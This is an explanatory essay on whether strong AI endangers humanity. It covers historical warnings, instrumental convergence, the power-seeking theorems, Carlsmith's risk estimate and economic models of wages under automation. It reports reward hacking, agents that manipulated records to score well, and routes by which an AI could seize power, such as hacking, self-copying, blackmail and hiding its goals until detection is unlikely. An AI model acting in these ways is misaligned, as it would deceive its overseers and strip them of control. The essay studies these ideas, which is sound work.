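# Strong AI as a danger to human work and civilisation: the case for caution about creating self-directed digital minds

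## Strong AI, self-directed minds and the origins of the worry

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most mental work. Since the nineteenth century, writers and scientists have argued that such machines, once they could act for themselves, might displace or endanger humanity. In some versions of the argument, the machines escape human control. In others, human labour loses its value, or economies and governments come to run without people, without any moment of escape. Some who accept the danger want engineers to build only tools, which do a task when a person asks and have no projects of their own. Others think the danger is overstated, and a few think it is real but worth accepting.

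### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 to name a view he wanted to refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes strong AI in Searle's sense as the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands and has a mind. Searle responded with a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and replies to written Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. The replies look fluent, but the person understands neither the questions nor the replies. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, and therefore that no program is enough for a mind.

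Most people now use "strong AI" to describe a level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence also describe levels of ability. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the work people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

The case for danger depends only on what a machine can do. Even if Searle was right that the room understands nothing, it could still put a translator out of work. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, heard both meanings come up in a hotel bar conversation in 1998. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicting that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replying that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. That is a serious objection to Kurzweil, who hoped to live on as a machine,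 but it does not help a person whom the machine displaces. Consciousness does matter to whether a world inherited by machines would contain anything of value, but that question concerns how bad the outcome would be, and the machines could bring it about whether or not they were conscious.

### Intelligence, self-direction and consciousness

In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals. A self-directed AI chooses its own intermediate goals and pursues them over long periods with little human instruction. Consciousness means having any experiences. A chess program is intelligent in one narrow field and has almost no self-direction, since it only responds to its opponent's moves.

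A coding agent can have the first two properties to a high degree while the third remains an open question. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Nobody can dictate every step of a job that size, so the engineer sets the goal and the system has to break the work into pieces, test them and change course when something fails. Nobody has settled whether Claude experienced anything while doing this, and the code would run the same either way.

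Self-direction comes in degrees, and so does the worry about it. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. If engineers regain control within a week, the episode is an accident. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. In the second case, everyone might live and be healthy, safe and well entertained, but have no way of ever changing the arrangement. Existential catastrophes differ from ordinary disasters because they are permanent. Mass unemployment would be a calamity, but it would become existential only if people could never recover their say in what happened next.

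### Revolt, replacement or dependence

The texts that started the worry mostly describe replacement, in which machines surpass people and take their place, or dependence, in which people rely on machines so heavily that they can no longer refuse them. Films have taught people to picture the danger instead as a revolt, with machines turning on their makers.

The comparison with domestic animals goes back to the English writer Samuel Butler, who applied the theory of evolution to watches and steam engines in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper dated 13 June 1863. He reasoned that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness drives the evolution of machines as natural selection drives that of animals. He also argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants and were gaining the power to regulate themselves. In time, he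 predicted, they would be the superior race, and man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and said that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

Much of Butler's letter is a joke (he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but the mechanism it describes is serious. Nobody makes a foolish choice, since each improvement suits the person who pays for it, and the harm comes only from the combined effect. Butler feared that humans would come to depend on machines and that machines would eventually replace them as the ruling species.

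The mathematician Alan Turing reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited Butler's novel *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his warnings from that year, that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote". Turing feared that machines would replace people, but he said little about why a machine would want control or how it would get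 it, which leaves a large gap in his argument.

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he drew on programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program reviewed the record of past games, adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. So the reassuring claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in was false.

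Wiener then argued that an operator can stop a machine only by learning what it is doing in time to act. A fast machine may finish before anyone understands its course, even if its designers could have worked it out eventually. An off switch is then useless because nobody knows when to press it. Speed also makes mistakes about the goal much more dangerous. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. A machine that learns to fight a push-button war from a war game may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now use "alignment" to mean how far a system pursues what the people it serves want.

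Here the machine does exactly what its instructions specify, which is the opposite of revolt. Wiener came closer to the fear of dependence when he wrote about slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but no slave can be completely both. A clever Greek slave must often have run the affairs of his less intelligent Roman master. Wiener thought the machine dominance that Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines improved.

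The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The weak step in the argument is the repetition, because the chain becomes an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the pace up, which Good took for granted. He also thought the machine would probably be built in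 the twentieth century, but it was not.

Good (1959) had earlier told an IBM audience, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that people would no longer need to work once machines took over the problems of science and technology, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Machines would thus replace people first in the laboratory and then in every job. Good said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He did not say how extermination would come about.

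Joy's 2000 essay combined the worry that machines would replace people with the worry that people would come to depend on them. He took the second from a passage quoted in a book by Kurzweil, which had troubled him before he turned the page and found, to his embarrassment, that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions would be better, until society grew too complex for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not expect machines to seize power or people to hand it over knowingly. If people did keep control, he thought it would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. This second outcome does not fit neatly within the definition of existential catastrophe, because a few people would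 still be shaping the future.

Joy drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec to explain how robots might replace people. Moravec argued that in a completely free market robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though he allowed that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in style, perhaps for a long while. Joy himself added the danger that robots, unlike bombs, may multiply by copying themselves. Butler had hoped machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to reproduce them, but Joy expected that need to end. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, was calmer because he expected the changes to come gradually and people to get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski's scenario also works through gradual change that people get used to.

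None of the five writers relied on machines that resent their makers. The closest modern idea to a machine revolt is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gain resources, keep running and resist interference. Such behaviour could have the effects of a revolt without any ill will. The modern version of Butler's fear is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them.

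### What AI agents can do in December 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also work in very large teams. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, though a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit. Chandra and colleagues, in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day, and it got 49 right. Agents do less well on open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), tried six recent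 models on tasks from its own research, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Whether such agents already count as strong AI depends on how much mental work consists of clearly defined questions.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides seldom disagree about present AI systems, so better information about those systems would settle less of the argument than one might expect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects and broke the argument for each into premises of five kinds: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The models also filled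 in premises that the speakers had left unsaid. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

The models then paired each optimistic argument on a topic with each pessimistic one from a different speaker to determine whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, which premises clashed. A clash counted as a root if it did not depend on the others. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk but only 37% of those on jobs, so many apparent opponents on jobs could accept each other's conclusions.

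If people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the paired columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of root clashes | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of root clashes | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
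| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

In a typical disagreement, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of strong AI is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capabilities will develop gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

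The guests on one podcast don't represent everyone with a stake in AI, and truck drivers might well argue about values more than executives do. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately, but not that they classified the disagreements correctly. The method could also miss values because speakers rarely state them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models identified unstated values too, and that an earlier project also traced the dispute to causes and forecasts, after months of structured discussion between opposing experts. Some pairs of speakers do disagree about values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but half of their root disagreements concern whether the change is desirable and what society owes to those it harms.

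Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree over whether AI's behaviour is designed or emergent. Optimists treat AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and correct. Several add that it will lack the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed by people and not shaped by evolution. Pessimists treat AI as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. Their most common argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people.

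Speakers in the corpus disagree about whether AI will affect jobs as earlier machines did. Seventeen argue that automation takes over routine tasks and moves people up to work that needs more judgement, and eight argue that new jobs have offset the losses before and will again. The opposing argument is that earlier machines left thinking to people and AI does not, so new jobs will not offset the losses this time. Only two speakers argue that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. A more common pessimistic view, held by six, is that the gains will go to a few.

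## The argument that self-directed AI would escape human control

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason why machines would seek control, which Turing's warning had lacked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline, the argument is that a highly capable machine can have almost any goal, and training does not let its makers choose that goal reliably. Almost any goal gives the machine reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A capable enough machine can act on those reasons, and people may never get control back.

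*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) sets out the argument in numbered premises because its defenders had rarely written it out in full. This version concludes only that people could build AI that threatens humanity's existence, and it is harder to show that they probably will.

### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing. It does not give the program a new goal, such as winning or relieving poverty, even after the program learns what people mean by "good".

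If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a superintelligent machine to work out the right values and adopt them. But the thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith relays the philosopher David Chalmers's point that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. So the argument also needs a claim about how people actually make AI.

### What training rewards

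Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common, rather than by writing a goal into it. One danger is that the score does not measure what the developers wanted. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the argument's conclusion but describes several failures of this kind. One agent, whose reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end instead.

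Even when the score used to train a system is well designed, the system can learn a goal that matches that score only in training. For example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when it was placed in a world full of keys.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It listed sensible strategies for curing cancer, and when he suggested infecting everyone, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is a fair answer to the worry that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to understand an instruction, but it is weaker evidence about how one would act, because a system can know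 what people want and still pursue a high score. AI agents in a 2026 security test manipulated records and attacked an outside platform to get a good mark, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

### Reasons to stay on and gain resources

A system told to book a flight cannot do so if it is switched off, and extra money and computing power would make the booking more certain. It therefore has a reason to stay on and acquire resources, even if it does not value survival or money for their own sake. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same reasoning holds for nearly every goal. Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected sufficiently advanced AI to have them "unless explicitly counteracted", though LeCun thinks designed systems would lack them.

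Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an AI would tend to seek self-improvement, since better reasoning helps with almost any goal. This gives the machines in Good's intelligence explosion a motive to keep improving. Vold and Harris also collect reasons why the explosion might never happen. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio speculated that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall-of-complexity", which might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not cleverer. Chalmers noted that a machine might find further improvements not worth the effort, or might lack the resources to make them.

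### From motive to permanent loss

Carlsmith lists ways an agent with a reason to seek power might try to get it: breaking into other computers, running many copies of itself, stealing or earning money, hiring or blackmailing people, influencing politics, and taking over automated factories and weapons. Much of this could look peaceful, since selling useful services also brings power. But the agent would face many obstacles. For example, a chip factory costs billions and is hard to hide, and success at hacking depends on the defences in place at the time. An agent with long-term goals might therefore behave well for years and seek power only once the risk of detection was worth taking, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that its goals were good.

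Bostrom's version of the argument relies on one system gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as enough of a lead to dominate the world. Carlsmith's version does not require a single dominant system, because the failures of many systems could add up. In his account, this would differ from an ordinary accident because the systems would be working against people. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up.

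Evidence that AI could cause enormous damage does not establish that humanity would die out or permanently lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live scattered across the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail, and anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could never recover their influence.

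### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the strongest form of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect every person on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

Proponents of this argument say that engineers cannot choose what an AI system will want, because they grow it through training rather than craft it. They compare training to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food but left them enjoying artificial sweeteners that contain no energy. They expect that a superintelligence would likewise want things only loosely related to what its training rewarded, and that a world arranged to satisfy those preferences would almost certainly have no place for people. They also argue that engineers would get only one try. People normally learn from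 failed rockets and reactors, but if a system able to kill everyone failed, nobody would be left to learn from it.

The comparison with evolution supports the claim that goals can drift during training, but it gives less support to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about where the drift ends. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system, look inside it and change how they train it. Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about comparing humanity to chimpanzees, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can learn little about strong systems by testing weak ones, and much of their disagreement with more moderate pessimists is about this point.

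### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, simple model worlds made up of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises the agent's reward over time.

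Suppose an agent must choose between accepting shutdown, which leads to one particular outcome, and staying on, which lets it bring about any one of three others. Each outcome's reward is drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, and the agent cares only about the final outcome. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for a quarter of the possible goals and staying on is best for three quarters. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best for 99 goals in 100. Staying on is best for most goals because it makes more outcomes available, even though nobody has given the agent a wish to survive.

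The general theorems do not require random rewards. They apply to any set of rewards, shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way. For example, rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be arranged among shutdown and three other outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on another outcome in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that in more complicated worlds, if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as the smaller.

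They also define power, as the average over many possible goals of how well an agent could do from a given state:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being there now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an inescapable shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average reward for a single state. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards.

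None of this involves people yet. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care about the far future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad starts from an ambiguity in Bostrom's wording, which could mean either that power would help with many goals or that agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A catastrophe would require agents that care so little about people that they would accept disempowering everyone to achieve their goals. Power in the theorems' sense does not imply such indifference, since an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options.

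A second objection applies the same counting method to a different case. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Suppose that in the toy case Dreamland has nine outcomes where shutdown had one. It then contains nine of the twelve outcomes, so three quarters of goals favour entering it. If the theorems are a good guide to real agents, engineers can make them safe by offering them enough harmless states. If that sounds absurd because any sensible agent would treat these states as much the same, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what agents choose. I think this is the most damaging of the objections because it requires no optimism about machine morality.

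The argument from shuffling an agent's values has a similar weakness. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show that he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing and learning did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI's values at random either. Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence", which likewise finds that agents may favour keeping their options open. Gallow denies that this leads them to disempower people, since doing so might close off options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. He argues that showing agents would seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

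Defenders have extended the mathematics. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the results do not depend on perfect optimisation and cover any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. This answers critics who say that real systems are never optimal, but not the Dreamland objection, because the argument still counts outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the prediction applies to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

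A better reply considers the agents developers select instead of agents with random goals. Developers select agents that finish long, difficult tasks, and money, access and staying switched on are useful for those tasks. Even if most agents had scruples, a few widely used ones without them might be enough to create the danger. But this reply depends on facts about training, which can also select against grabbing power, and the theorems do not show which pressure is stronger. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot.

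### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the premises above it were true. The last column gives the running product, which falls as each premise is added.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
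| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
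| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the result the most. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless they deceived their testers. He also considered a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, to be far short of the end of human control. Serious failures would probably bring recalls, new laws and international agreements, and people have held back from some tempting technologies before, such as human cloning. Those corrections could fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from accidents, or if careful developers lost ground to rivals who skipped costly safety work. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

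These figures are Carlsmith's personal estimates from 2021 and 2022. The method is still in use, and its main merit is that two people with very different totals can find the premise they disagree on. However, the totals depend heavily on the probabilities chosen. When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Few people can estimate such probabilities to within ten percentage points, yet adding ten points to each premise, with the last capped at 100%, gives a total of nearly 13%, while subtracting ten gives less than 2%.

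The number of premises also affects the estimate. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra one tends to lower the overall probability. They may also underestimate how much the truth of one premise should raise their confidence in the next. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith checked for it by condensing the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. He also noted that the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He also had reasons for a lower estimate, since he distrusted such specific stories about the future and knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already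 worried about it.

Progress in AI also changes Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who thinks the agents of December 2026 already satisfy the first two premises can set both to 100%, and keeping the other four figures unchanged then gives about 10%. Even that would not be the total risk from AI, because Carlsmith's argument covers only misaligned agents. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining misaligned agents, human misuse and reckless competition in one formula, since each works differently.

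### Estimates in late 2026

Some of the people most worried about AI now think it could escape human control within years. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that Donald Trump would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He thought the odds would be about even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hoped the probability was much lower because they would not go quite that fast, but he still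 called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

Christiano told the audience that no quantitative model lies behind any such number and that no set of past cases can supply one. Infobae gives his own September estimates of a catastrophic loss of control as 4% within one year and 15% within three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the higher figure of about 10% in November. The September and November estimates may not describe exactly the same event, but a change of that size in two months suggests that the evidence does not determine the number.

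Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). In September he had described instrumental convergence, saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Yet Hinton does not call himself a doomer. He told the Guardian, "My gut is that we're still in control" (quoted in TechRadar, *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*).

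Much of Christiano's new evidence concerns what AI can do. Infobae reports that he pointed to a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, on which the share AI systems completed acceptably rose in a year from under 2% to about 40%. He also raised his probability of continued acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds over two months, though he described the data as low-confidence. He said three researchers from the evaluation group METR reached a similar conclusion after weeks with Anthropic's private data but could not publish their results. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months, though Christiano's own forecast ran from several months to several years.

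An AI takeover would require motive as well as capability. In October Christiano saw a real chance that within six to 18 months people would struggle to prevail against AI systems "if they wanted to escape human control" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). There is less evidence about whether they would want to. He argues that training by reward can push agents to undermine control, gather resources and conceal what they are doing (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), and he treats the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an early case. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, with two main differences, which were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome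 and had no ambition to take over completely.

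## The argument that AI would strip human labour of its value

AI could make most people's labour worth little even if it did exactly what its owners asked, because the owners would have a cheaper way to get the work done. A takeover, by contrast, requires AI systems that pursue something their makers did not intend. In most economic models of full automation, wages make up a shrinking share of a growing economy. Economists disagree more about how high wages would be. Some expect them to end up higher than before AGI, and others think they could fall too low to buy food.

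### Why machines raised wages before

Two centuries ago the economist David Ricardo came to fear that machinery would throw people out of work. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Ricardo was right about the jobs he knew, which machines did take over. Yet the share of prime-age adults in work is now close to its record high. Cheaper goods left people with money to spend on services, and those services needed workers.

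Wages rose because the new machines still needed people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Patel explain that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, hands become scarce and their price goes up. This works only while production needs hands somewhere, as it always has so far. Trammell told Patel that even for American computers and electronics, about half the income still goes to workers, counting everyone along the supply chain. AI and robots that could do every job could run the whole chain without workers.

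The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, can fall while wages rise. A worker who produces $100 a day and receives 60% of it earns $60. If automation raises output to $200 and cuts the worker's share to 40%, the wage rises to $80. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that something like this has already happened. The American labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and they estimate that the falling share produced about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. The estimate assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because large firms gained the power to hold pay down, the fall made workers worse off.

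How long wages can keep rising depends on how easily AI replaces people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms cut their use of human work relative to AI when human work becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1/α, where α measures the weight of ordinary buildings and equipment in production. If α is a third, more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share for any σ between 1 and 3. Machines that can do any job as well as a person have a σ far above 3, so adding more of them lowers wages unless something else grows too.

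*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into tiny tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs for each. If tasks have no upper limit of difficulty, and enough difficult ones always remain, people never run out of work and wages may rise for ever. If there is a limit, which is plausible because a human brain is finite, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds equipment for them to use. In simulations where AI masters every task within five or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages still collapse as the last tasks are automated.

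### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a gentler conclusion about wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, begins with an equation for each kind of work:

Work done = human labour + compute / α

Compute is the available computing power, and α is the amount of it needed to do one unit of human work. If α is 5, ten units of compute do as much as two people. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which every α is finite, so that enough compute can do any job. This includes physical jobs, which computers do by controlling machines. It also includes jobs that seem to need a human touch, because he assumes that quantity can make up for its absence. For example, few people would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI one, as good as the best in the world, were available at any hour. His other main assumption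 is that compute grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, running deliveries or advancing science, unless the price of that work soars. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which he tentatively suggests includes crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics. Since the number of people is limited, AI must eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. People can work alongside it or do supplementary jobs that are not worth using compute on.

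Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's usefulness, because neither can produce much alone. Afterwards their contributions simply add up:

Output = A × (compute + compute that workers save) + value of supplementary work that only people do

A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. A worker whose job would otherwise take five units of compute frees those units for other uses, which adds 5A to output. In a competitive market, the worker's wage is 5A, because employers would rent the compute rather than pay more. Workers in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, so employers have no reason to replace them.

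As compute grows, output grows with it but the wage stays near this cap, so the labour share tends to zero even though the wage does not. Restrepo proves that total wages, and so the average wage for a fixed workforce, end at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose that after AGI a group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and went back to producing things the old way. They would produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if a competitive market has already arranged production as efficiently as it can.

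### How small labour's share could become

In the same model, the labour share cannot exceed the compute needed to copy all human work divided by the sum of that compute and all the compute that exists. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for one human brain. Taking 10^17 for each of 8 billion people gives 8 × 10^26 operations a second for humanity.

| Total compute (operations a second) | Ceiling on labour's share of income |
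|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.9999% |
| 10^27 | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.08% |

The lowest of these totals is an estimate for 2023, but its ceiling does not describe that year's economy, because the formula applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work and leaves out income from buildings and land. If compute doubled every year, it would grow from 10^21 to 10^27 in about 20 years and reach 10^30 in another ten. Better software that let an AI do a person's work with a thousandth of the computation would lower the ceiling as much as a thousandfold increase in compute.

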